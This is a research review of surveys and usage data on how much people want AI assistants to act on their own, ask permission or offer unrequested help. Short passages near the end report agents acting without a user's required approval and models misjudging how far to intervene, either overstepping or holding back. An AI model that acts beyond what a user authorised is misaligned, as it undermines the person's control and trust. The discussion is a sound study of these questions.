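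Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, measures something closer to delegation. It counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task with little further input, and as augmented if the two work on it together. Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition that 52% of conversations in the Claude chat app in November 2025 were augmented and 45% were automated. Automated use had been slightly ahead in the previous edition. By February 2026 the augmented share was 53%, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. If using chatbots for longer steadily led people to hand over whole tasks, the augmented share should probably have fallen, unless new users offset the change.

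Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest edition found, suggests that how much people delegate depends heavily on the product they use. It rates Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human message.

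A gap of 0.26 points remained when both products ran on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, so a better model doesn't explain the whole difference. The remaining gap may partly reflect which product people choose. Someone who wants to discuss each paragraph will probably use chat, and someone who wants a finished post may go straight to the agent.

In linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users, those who used Claude in more automated ways thought AI could do more of their work. Cause and effect are again unclear. Anthropic suggests that people who hand over whole tasks may find out what AI can do, or that people who already believe in AI's abilities may be more willing to hand tasks over. Only the first explanation would mean that experience leads to delegation.

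Agents for everyday tasks would provide a better test than chatbots. The search company Perplexity has studied two of its own agents, and Johnston and colleagues summarise the results. In 2025, Yang and colleagues found that people used Perplexity's browser agent for a broad range of tasks, including shopping, travel, learning and job-seeking. In 2026, Yang and colleagues compared matched tasks in Perplexity's search product and its more autonomous agent, Computer. The agent did substantially more of the work, took less time and widened the range of tasks people attempted. So the willingness to hand work over extends beyond programmers, at least among people who chose to try an agent. Neither result shows whether those people approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience.

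## How the wish to delegate changes with the task

The view that people want to be asked first and the view that they hand over more work as they gain experience both imply that a person wants one general level of autonomy from an assistant. On the third view, there is no such level, because what a person wants depends on the task. The traveller might want her agent to do all of the rebooking, but only to suggest ways of coping when the disruption sets off her fear of flying. Back at work, she might let it prepare her expenses claim but still write her whole presentation herself.

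If this is right, general survey questions group very different wishes together. When 60% of American adults told Pew that they would let AI assist them "a little" with daily tasks, some may have meant a little help with everything, and others a lot of help with some tasks and none with the rest.

### Nine areas of life

The most direct evidence comes from a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which each respondent rated tasks from all nine areas of life. The table shows how much of a task respondents wanted an AI to do, on average, from 0 (none) through 2 (a moderate amount) to 4 (all).

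| Area | One of its five tasks | Average (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights, hotels and transit | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding or creating recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace support | Preparing reimbursement claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
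| Creative work | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Exploring coping strategies | 1.51 |

The averages for travel and mental health differ by 0.89, nearly a full step on the scale, which is also the average difference within a person. The other eight areas are all within half a point of each other, so the evidence that the wish to delegate depends on the task looks fairly modest from the averages alone.

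The averages don't show how widely answers varied. In mental health, 31.8% of answers were "none", compared with 10.4% in travel. Personal finance has a middling average partly because people disagreed, with 18.7% wanting the AI to do nothing and 17.0% wanting it to do everything.

### Handing over the work but keeping the decision

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want bounded autonomy, where the AI does most of the work and the person makes the consequential decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

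The researchers' coding of the open answers supports this conclusion less well than the quotations do. Respondents who wanted at least some automation described how the AI should do the task, and a researcher coded 2,156 of these answers, often giving one answer several codes. In 48.0% of them, people asked the AI to carry out the task on its own. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval, choice or override for the person. Even if all of these also asked the AI to carry out the task on its own, more than four in five requests for autonomous execution did not mention such control.

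Wheeler and colleagues also point to the 25.6% of answers that combined autonomous execution with assistance or collaboration. But a request like "compare the fares for me and book the cheapest" also combines assistance with autonomous execution, and it leaves the traveller nothing to approve.

But the 8.8% figure probably underestimates how many people want the final say. The question was how the AI should perform the task, and someone can care about approval without thinking to mention it. Many of the tasks, such as making a packing list, involve nothing that needs approving. People also didn't get the question in the 16% of ratings where they wanted no automation. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked directly about high-stakes actions, around eight in ten respondents preferred an AI that asks permission.

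The open answers are fairly good evidence that people will let an AI carry out tasks, and that they are much more willing to do this for some tasks than for others. In 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, people asked the AI to do the job, while in 91.9% of answers about support in emotional distress, they asked for help or collaboration. The answers don't show how many people would insist on approving the result.

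### Tasks at work

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of tasks, all from paid work. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs. The resulting database, WORKBank, contains 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, taken from the US Department of Labor's list of tasks for each occupation.

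Workers first described their work in a recorded mini-interview. For each task, they reported how worried they would be about being replaced if an AI could do it completely, and how much they enjoyed doing it. They then rated how much they wanted an AI to do it for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). This order reminds people of what they might lose before they give that rating, which should make their answers more cautious than in a quick poll.

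Even so, 46.1% of tasks averaged above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Since 3 means "moderately", workers would still quite like to hand over a task that scores just below it. When workers gave a task 3 or more, their most common reason, chosen in 69% of cases, was to free up time for higher-value work. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or higher, and 6% averaged 2 or lower.

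Wishes varied widely within single occupations, as the third reading predicts. Logistics analysts gave an average rating of 4.33 to applying analytic methods to predict or control operations, among the highest in the WORKBank database, and 1.50 to contacting potential vendors about whether materials are available, among the lowest. However, only eleven logistics analysts took part, and a typical task has at most about eight ratings, so the highest and lowest averages in the database are partly due to chance.

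### Needed or wanted

Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which later studies have adopted. At H1, the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. At H3, the person and the agent work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4, the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it needs continuous human involvement to function at all.

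Workers placed each task on this scale, and 52 AI experts rated the level that was feasible with the technology of the time. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. Shao and colleagues interpret this to mean that workers prefer more human agency than experts think necessary.

But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A payroll clerk who hates correcting old pay errors might want an AI to take over the task, yet expect it to get half the corrections wrong without her. She would answer 5 when asked how much she wants AI to do the task, and H4 when asked how much collaboration it needs. An editor might believe that an AI could write a passable article alone, and so answer H1, but still want to write it himself.

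The 47.5% could therefore mostly reflect a disagreement about what AI could do in early 2025. Workers know more about the hidden difficulties of their jobs, and experts know more about agents. Agents have since become much more capable, so both groups might choose lower levels today.

Newer work has the same ambiguity. Wheeler and colleagues refer to "desired collaboration", but they asked how much collaboration would be "needed for successful completion". The answers had no independent relationship with how much of a task people wanted the AI to do, which makes sense if need and desire differ. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers Shao and colleagues' question and treated the answers as a judgement of feasibility, which is closer to the question's wording.

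### How much the task explains

A survey about cars comes closer to asking about approval itself. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 drivers, nearly all of them living in Germany, how far an in-car agent should go with each of fourteen functions. The drivers could choose from five levels:

- 0: the driver does it without support
- 1: the driver does it with suggestions from the system
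- 2: the system does it if the driver approves
- 3: the system does it unless the driver vetoes it
- 4: the system does it

The same drivers chose an average level of 2.77 for giving a weather update and 2.48 for adapting the ambient lighting, but 1.48 for overtaking the vehicle ahead, 1.15 for sending a text message and 0.53 for starting a movie. Across all functions, they chose approval 534 times and veto 258 times. For many drivers, the limit seems to fall between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, though it varies by function.

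Zepf and colleagues also found that differences between functions accounted for 20% of the variation in answers, and differences between drivers for another 20%. The remaining 60% was a mixture of noise and individual drivers' preferences about individual functions. For example, one driver might want the car to choose the music but never adjust the seat, and another might want the reverse. Drivers answered only once about each function, so the survey can't separate such preferences from careless or changeable answers.

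In WORKBank, the task explains even less. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues estimate that differences between tasks account for about 5% of the variation in the wish to delegate. The figure rises to 40.5% in a subset of 238 tasks, but they chose those tasks because workers agreed about them and rated them far from the average, which almost guarantees a higher figure.

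These results are good evidence for the third reading if it means that a person wants different arrangements for different tasks. They give much less support to the version in which a given task calls for the same arrangement for nearly everyone, since people differ so much over the same task.

### Features on which the studies agree

Several studies have tried to explain these differences by the features of a task. The earliest, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), predates today's chatbots. It proposed four factors: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. About 1,000 people each rated one of 100 tasks and chose one of four arrangements for it, from no AI assistance to full automation. No task had an average close to full automation. The survey can show which features correlate with the wish to delegate, but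 not whether the same person's wishes change from task to task, because each person rated only one.

Zepf and colleagues tested twelve characteristics, which they developed from a workshop with six experts. They trained statistical models to predict the preferred level from drivers' ratings of these characteristics, then shuffled the ratings of one characteristic at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The models ranked unfamiliar functions in roughly the right order but predicted individual drivers' choices poorly. A model given only the function's name did about as well as the best model given all twelve ratings.

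The studies agree most clearly that people want to keep tasks they value doing. In WORKBank, the more workers enjoyed a task, the less they wanted to automate it, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). In the survey by Ghia and colleagues, workers who found a task more pointless wanted an AI to do more of it, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in pointlessness. Their model held the task constant, so this is a difference between people who do the same task. How pointless a task like processing loan applications seems may depend more on the clerk than on the task.

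Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted less automation when they worried that it would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling, but the effect is small. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" lowers the wish to delegate by about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 4. In Lubars and Tan's survey, people were much less willing to delegate reading their child a bedtime story than scheduling an important business meeting, even though they thought scheduling the meeting was riskier. But only about five people rated each of these tasks, and across all 100 tasks, motivation had no statistically significant relationship with delegation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

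In WORKBank, workers' wish to hand over a task was only weakly correlated (0.17) with experts' ratings of AI's ability to do it. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found that workers associate creativity, happiness and freedom more with the tasks AI is most likely to affect than with other tasks.

Trust in the AI to do the task is the strongest predictor of delegation in both surveys that measured it. In Wheeler and colleagues' model, each extra point of trust is associated with about 0.47 points more automation, roughly six times the effect of a point of worry about fulfilment. In Lubars and Tan's survey of tasks people would do themselves, trust in the AI's ability correlated with delegation at 0.52.

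Some of this agreement may come from asking nearly the same question twice. A peer reviewer of Lubars and Tan's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) warned that people could mistake "I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task" for a question about whether to delegate it. Wheeler and colleagues' question, "How much do you trust an AI agent to complete this task for you?", could be misread in the same way.

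People also seem reluctant to delegate tasks that depend on human understanding or creativity. Lubars and Tan found that tasks requiring social skills or creativity were less delegable. In WORKBank, workers in arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17.1% of their tasks. Mental health ranks last in Wheeler and colleagues' table.

Most of the five tasks under communication involve little that is personal, so its place near the top of that table may not be an exception. The tasks are drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. Text messages in the car may score low because drivers don't want the agent to send a message unseen, even if they are happy for it to draft one.

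### Features on which they conflict

The evidence on stakes is mixed. In the car study, safety risk was the most important predictor of how much autonomy drivers wanted, and the risk of embarrassment or disapproval also mattered. Drivers wanted less autonomy when either risk was higher. Similarly, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people used its output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks but only 13% of those about high-stakes ones.

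Lubars and Tan found no significant relationship between risk and delegation after correcting for the number of tests. In Wheeler and colleagues' model, how much a task affected people's own long-term well-being, or that of people they cared about, made no independent difference to delegation.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the conflict. Zepf and colleagues asked separately whether a function could create a safety risk and whether it could improve safety. Drivers wanted more autonomy where it might make them safer and less where it might create a risk. A question about how much a task affects someone's well-being covers both the harm and the good an agent might do, so the two could cancel out. This can't explain Lubars and Tan's result, because they asked specifically about the consequences of failure.

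The studies also disagree about privacy. In the car study, average privacy concern fell steadily as the preferred level of autonomy rose. Wheeler and colleagues found no independent effect of privacy concern, and even their averages by area don't show a close match between concern and willingness to delegate. People were equally concerned about privacy in personal finance and mental health, but much more willing to delegate in finance. However, the study's model also adjusts for trust. If the traveller trusts her agent less because she fears it will sell her passport details, that effect would be counted under trust, and privacy would look irrelevant.

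In WORKBank, workers gave repetition as a reason in 46.6% of the cases where they favoured automation, and the Industry-Wide Forum's participants also favoured agents for repetitive work. But in the car, repetitiveness made no measurable contribution to the predictions. One possible reason is that the in-car functions are mostly quick, so a driver who delegates changing the song thirty times a week avoids much less tedium than a clerk who delegates sorting receipts every Friday.

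## Whether people want help they did not ask for

People who have decided how much of a task to hand over must still decide whether the assistant should offer help or wait to be asked. On the fourth reading, they welcome unrequested help as long as it is likely to be useful, comes at a good moment and stops where they want it to.

An agent can offer help unprompted and still need approval before it acts. For example, it might message the traveller to ask whether it should book the 07:05, then do nothing until she answers. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should always ask before it acts has ruled out an unapproved purchase, but she hasn't said whether she would welcome that message.

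### The Office Assistant

In the late 1990s, Microsoft offered unrequested help to a very large number of people through the Office Assistant, an animated character in Office 97 that was a paperclip unless the user chose another. If someone typed an address followed by "Dear", the paperclip appeared, said they seemed to be writing a letter, and offered to help. Some beginners found it useful, but many users hated it. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP and dropped it from Office 2007.

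Most people in the surveys want an AI to ask before it acts. Clippy, the paperclip assistant in Microsoft Office, did ask before helping with a letter, but people still disliked it. Being able to decline an offer of help is evidently not enough to make the offer welcome.

Part of the problem was that the offers were poorly targeted. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes the Microsoft research prototype that inspired the Office Assistant. The prototype estimated what a person might need help with and how likely they were to want help at that moment. It opened a small help window only when that likelihood passed a threshold, which the user could change with a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The window didn't interrupt typing, and if the user ignored it, it disappeared with a brief apology.

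Microsoft used the research in Office 97 to interpret requests for help, but simpler rules decided when the Office Assistant offered tips. The Assistant also kept no lasting record of a user's skill, so it had little way to tell whether a secretary was writing her first letter or her thousandth. Horvitz recalls that the researchers had worried the tips would be distracting.

He is not a neutral witness, since the product team had chosen not to use his method, and he reports no direct comparison in which users preferred the slider. Still, the paperclip's failure seems much better evidence against poorly targeted offers of help than against such offers in general.

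### When unrequested help is worth giving

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a rule for when an assistant should act unasked. Its example is LookOut, a program that read the email a person had just opened and could bring up their calendar with a draft appointment. LookOut estimated from the words in the message how likely the person was to want this. Its initial training used about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar.

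Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help, given what the assistant has observed. The assistant can act or wait, and the user may or may not want help, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting, or of waiting, is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

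- Acting: *p* × (utility of acting when she wants help) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of acting when she doesn't)
- Waiting: *p* × (utility of waiting when she wants help) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of waiting when she doesn't)

The assistant should act if the first total is higher. The comparison is easier to read with two differences in place of the four utilities. Let *B*, the benefit of wanted help, be how much better acting is than waiting when the user wants help. Let *C*, the cost of unwanted help, be how much worse acting is than waiting when she doesn't. Acting is then better if

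*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the assistant should act if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose a message about new flights is worth 4 to the traveller if she wants it. If she is sitting at the gate with nothing to do, an unwanted message only makes her glance at her phone, a harm of, say, 1. The agent should then send the message if the probability that she wants it is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If she is presenting to a client and the message would appear on the big screen, the harm might be 6, which raises the threshold to 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.6. An agent that puts the probability at 0.5 should therefore message her at the gate but not during the presentation.

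If an assistant offers help whenever the probability that the user wants it is at least 0.2, almost four in five of its offers can be unwanted even when it follows the rule perfectly. The tenth unwanted tip of the day probably annoys people more than the first, so a designer who measures how much one interruption annoys people and assumes that later ones are no worse will set the threshold too low.

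Horvitz expects the harm done by unwanted or missing help to vary with circumstances. An unwanted window bothers people more when they are concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for offering help. It may bother them less on a large screen, where it covers less of their work. People in a hurry lose more when help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold. Being busy can therefore raise or lower the threshold. A traveller running to another gate, for example, has no attention to spare for a message but may badly need the information in it.

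### Asking as a middle option

An assistant that is unsure can also ask. Suppose the action is now buying a ticket for the 07:05. Buying leaves the traveller 4 points better off if she wants the ticket and 6 points worse off if she doesn't, because she has to cancel it and chase a refund. If the assistant could only buy or wait, it should buy when *p*, the probability that she wants the ticket, is above 0.6.

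Suppose that answering a question lowers her payoff by 1. If she wants the ticket, being asked first leaves her with 3 instead of 4, and if she doesn't, she loses 1 instead of 6. The agent should then ask rather than wait when 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 0.25, and should buy without asking only when *p* is above about 0.83.

Asking gets her a ticket she might otherwise have missed between 0.25 and 0.6, and protects her from a purchase she might not have wanted between 0.6 and 0.83. But asking has no advantage when unwanted help would bother her no more than an unwanted question. If the agent would only save a list of flights where she can ignore it, asking permission would bother her more than the list would.

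Depending on how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment for the user to edit and save. Users could set the two probability thresholds that separated these responses. If LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing. Horvitz's principle was that an uncertain assistant should do less but do it correctly.

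The rule describes what an assistant should do once someone has estimated how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, but finding out how much people mind an unwanted offer or an unapproved action takes experiments.

### Choosing the moment

Even help that people want can come too early. Horvitz recorded how long several LookOut users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut was set to wait longer before offering help with those. The delays lasted seconds, and they are only a rough guide to when an offer becomes welcome, because someone might welcome one slightly before they would have opened the service themselves.

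For agents that can work for hours, a bigger question of timing is whether to do unrequested work now or while the user is away. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people about this as part of a study with 14 written scenarios. In one, a person is finishing a job application due that day, and the agent could also write up their work history for the next application. Doing so immediately would use up AI allowance the person needs for the current application, but the agent could instead do it overnight, after the allowance renews.

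Participants accepted help in only 26.7% of responses when it was immediate and competed with their current work. They accepted overnight help in 97.8% of responses, even though the result contained mistakes they would have to fix in the morning. They were willing to spend about 20 minutes on average fixing them.

The gap between these figures exaggerates how much people mind interruptions. People had a good reason to refuse the immediate help, however politely the agent offered it, because accepting could mean handing in a worse application. They also had a reason to use the overnight work despite its flaws, because otherwise they would have had to do that work from scratch.

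In a fairer comparison, reviewing the immediate help took only ten minutes away from the current task, and the person would still meet the deadline. Participants preferred the overnight version in 64.4% of responses and the immediate help in about a third. This suggests that many people would rather not break off what they are doing, even for a short interruption.

Under Horvitz's rule, an agent can act on a much weaker guess if it works in the background overnight and shows the results at breakfast, because useless work then takes up hardly any of the user's attention. The traveller might never want her agent to interrupt dinner with holiday ideas, but still be pleased to find some the next morning.

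### How far to go unasked

Oh and colleagues describe three depths of intervention for an agent that takes the initiative: preparing material without showing it, suggesting something for the user to review, and carrying it out without further confirmation. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, which suggest that people like initiative more than they like having an assistant decide for them.

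Peng and colleagues (2019) compared three versions of a service robot that helped people make decisions. The least proactive version made people spell out what they needed. The middle version guessed what they needed and let them check the guess. The most proactive version made strong assumptions and either suggested an action or took it. People preferred the middle version and found the most proactive one inappropriate because it intruded on their decision.

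By contrast, Whittaker and colleagues (2021) found that people preferred the most proactive of three robot characters, which seemed more energetic and upbeat. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. A robot can seem energetic without making people's choices for them, whereas Peng's most proactive robot took over part of the decision as well as speaking up, so that experiment can't show that people objected to its speaking up.

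Oh and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They specified how far a user wanted an agent to intervene, then asked participants to choose between two agents as if they were that user. In one scenario, a language learner has the agent monitor their class app and calendar and schedule review sessions, but has told it to ask before adding anything. In 88.3% of comparisons between agents that did equally good work, participants chose the one that stopped where the user wanted.

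Participants then chose between an agent that followed the user's instructions about when to ask and one that didn't but produced more complete content. In one scenario, the first agent asked before booking the review session but left out the meaning of one phrase, while the second included every phrase and meaning but booked without asking. When the user required approval, as here, participants chose the less complete agent in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, the less complete agent did so, while the more complete one asked a needless question. Participants chose the less complete agent in only 15.0% of these comparisons.

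So people seem to mind an unapproved action much more than an unnecessary question. In Horvitz's terms, an unwanted action has much lower utility than a question, so the agent should ask across a wide range of probabilities that the user wants the action.

However, the percentages depend on what was missing. Few people would mind adding one phrase to their notes, but they might choose differently if the agent that asked first got the day wrong. The study also measured reactions to an agent that ignored a standing instruction, which is worse than misjudging someone who never gave one. Each figure comes from only 60 comparisons, and the participants were students and professionals who already used AI most days.

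### What a wrong guess does to trust

An unwelcome action can also make people less willing to accept help later. Oh and colleagues had participants read four records of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week and rate their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 at three points. The agent's work was always correct, and only the depth of its intervention changed.

Average trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's preference stopped doing so, and rose by 1.27 points when an agent that had ignored the preference began to respect it. For the agent that behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated its last action as highly appropriate (4.71) but still trusted it less because of the earlier bad one. Trust also declined when an agent kept asking a user who had told it to go ahead.

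If real users react like this, a designer who counts only the immediate inconvenience will build an assistant that acts unasked too often. Suppose an unwanted calendar entry causes a loss of 1 from the effort of deleting it and 5 from reduced trust, while a wanted entry brings a gain of 4. Counting only the deletion, adding an entry is worthwhile if the probability that the user wants it is above 0.2. Counting both losses raises that threshold to 0.6. The real loss of trust could be smaller than in the study, because a person who has relied on an agent for a year has more evidence to judge it by than three days of somebody else's messages.

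Current agents may not be good enough at judging where to stop. Oh and colleagues also ran nine AI models through multi-day scenarios with simulated users, who differed in how far they wanted the agent to go on each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preferred depth 52.4% of the time, and the others did so 39% to 51% of the time. The models did worse with users who liked to delegate, because they were reluctant to act without asking. Judging by what the human participants chose, doing too little is a better mistake than doing too much. Newer models may have improved, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main tests.

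In the same tests, AI judges gave high trust ratings to agents that did good work, even when those agents often went further than the user wanted or stopped short. The human participants cared about this a great deal, so a developer who uses AI judges to grade an assistant could release one that people trust much less than the judges did.

### Who gets the credit

Unrequested help can be correct and well timed but still unwelcome because of how it makes the person look. Ghosh and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in June 2026. They showed 50 participants videos of a team meeting in which the leader dealt with human colleagues and an AI. The researchers varied how proactive and how competent the AI was, and every participant saw all the versions. Some participants judged how they would feel themselves, and others judged a coworker.

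A less proactive AI generally led to a stronger sense of owning the work, a more meaningful job and better feelings overall. It also raised job satisfaction, though this effect was clearer when people judged their own position than a colleague's. If an AI volunteers the answer in a meeting, the person who would have found it may have less to be proud of.

A less competent AI had similar benefits, which makes the results harder to apply, since few people would choose an assistant for being less competent. The experiment measured how people expected to feel about their work, and someone could feel less ownership of a report but still want help finishing it on time. The AI in the videos was also part of a team, and help given privately might do less damage to a person's image.

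The effect should also depend on the task, since people want to keep doing the tasks they value. If an agent rewrites the traveller's presentation overnight, she may feel that it is no longer quite hers, even if it is better.

Ghosh and colleagues also review a study that Meurisch and colleagues (2020) carried out in everyday settings. People were generally open to proactive support, but how much they wanted varied with their personality, their background and the area of life.

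### What people say after discussing proactive agents

The largest study of public views on AI assistants taking initiative is a deliberative poll from October 2024, reported in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences. Each country had its own sample and discussions, so this was in effect five polls. Another 1,033 people answered the same surveys before and after the discussions but did not take part in them.

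This second group makes the poll more convincing than a simple before-and-after survey, because AI was constantly in the news in 2024 and people might have changed their minds that month anyway. If those who took part changed their minds and the others didn't, the event is the likely cause. The comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing material.

Participants considered 19 proposals, along with lists of their benefits and drawbacks. Stanford reports that they became less inclined to call more proactive agents intrusive, and that they favoured proposals in which an AI asks clarifying questions before it produces anything. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* similarly reports support for agents that ask clarifying questions to personalise people's results.

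This is support for a mild kind of initiative. A clarifying question usually comes after the user has asked for something, as when a traveller requests a flight and the agent asks whether she minds an early start. Messaging her at dinner about a trip she hasn't mentioned would take much more initiative. The published findings also show which way opinion about intrusiveness changed, but not by how much, so a large share of participants could still think proactive agents are intrusive.

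Participants were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own if the agents aren't open about it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* also reports that they consistently favoured transparency and user control across topics. They supported human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, but wanted to know when an agent was doing this. Few of them are likely to have used an agent by October 2024, so they were mostly judging agents from a description.

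They also supported letting agents remember past conversations, especially with transparency and user controls. But they preferred to actively choose this rather than have memory on by default or be asked about it only once. This matters for unrequested help because an assistant can't estimate whether someone wants it without information about them. The traveller's agent can warn her about the cancelled flight only if it reads her email, and she may want the warning but not want to give the agent access to her inbox.

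## Why surveys and usage records disagree

In a Collective Intelligence Project survey, around eight in ten people preferred an AI that asks permission before taking high-stakes actions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at least once bypassed its permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands. These figures would contradict each other only if they covered the same people and the same kind of action.

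What people say and what they do may not conflict in EY's 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, although EY concludes that "what people do, not what they say" is shaping the adoption of AI. Seven in ten respondents agreed that human oversight remains essential, and 16% had recently let AI act for them. These could be entirely different people, because the two shares add up to only 86%. On shopping, respondents were more open to autonomy than their behaviour suggests, since 19% would prefer AI to buy household items by itself but only 10% had used an agent to buy something.

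### Who is in the records

One explanation is selection, since usage records and surveys cover different people. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent tool calls that Anthropic observed through its public API (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is far more practice than most survey respondents can have had.

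The software figure is a share of tool calls, not of people, so a programmer whose agent makes 500 calls in an afternoon counts as much as a hundred people whose agents make five each. It also doesn't show that people in other fields want AI to have less autonomy, since they may have no agent that can do their work.

Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in December 2024 and January 2025. If usage records simply captured the people keenest to delegate, these occupations should have had a larger share, so the finding makes the usual explanation based on selection harder to believe.

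The comparison is good evidence that usage is a poor guide to which workers want automation. It doesn't show whether workers want to approve what the AI does, because a payroll clerk who wants an AI to correct pay errors may still want to check each correction. It also doesn't account for how many people work in the ten occupations, which could be small. And Claude.ai was mainly a chatbot at the time, so the clerk had little reason to use it if it couldn't reach the payroll system, however much she wanted to be rid of the task.

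People also choose different products for different kinds of work. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding work moving out of collaborative chat and into more automated workflows. According to Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job*, people who signed up for Claude at least six months earlier collaborate with it more than newcomers do. More experienced users therefore appear to delegate less in chat but more in Claude Code. They may take the tasks they want to hand over elsewhere and use chat for work they want to discuss.

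By a rough estimate, selection by gender explains little of the disagreement. Women made up only 12% of the Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their usage in 2026, and the automated share of their use was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, after accounting for occupation. If half of the group had been women and the difference had stayed the same, the average automated share would have been less than three points lower.

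Experience with AI doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement either, at least judging by what people say. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, but only by 0.16 points on the 0-to-4 scale. That figure is adjusted for trust, which experience may increase, so the full difference could be larger. The disagreement also persists among programmers, for whom selection should matter least. In Stack Overflow's survey, 60% of respondents said they blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

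### The pull of the default

People tend to keep whatever setting they are given, so usage records partly reflect what the designer chose. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared having to opt in to something with having to opt out of it. On average, presetting an option increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

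The effect of defaults varied a lot around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Both might apply to a coding agent that asks before every action by default, because the setting looks like the company's safety advice and is already in place when people start using the product.

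Later work has cast some doubt on the size of such effects. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. They corrected for the tendency of positive results to get published more often. The average effect of nudges that alter the structure of a choice, including defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. Both corrected estimates had plausible ranges from zero to nearly 0.5, so the researchers called the evidence undecided.

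This isn't a direct correction of the 0.68, because the category mixes defaults with other nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own checks for publication bias also suggested that, if anything, larger effects were missing from the literature. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero overall average in the reanalysis depends on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. That assumption implies many unseen nudges that backfire, although 91% of the observed estimates are positive. None of the 58 datasets was about an AI agent, and the safest conclusion is probably that defaults often matter, sometimes a great deal, but that 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular setting.

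*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ donation study that shows why defaults matter when interpreting usage records. When the default was to donate, 82% of participants chose to donate, compared with 42% when the default was not to. In a third group, which had no default and had to choose, 79% chose to donate. Someone who saw only the 42% figure would have badly underestimated how many people wanted to donate.

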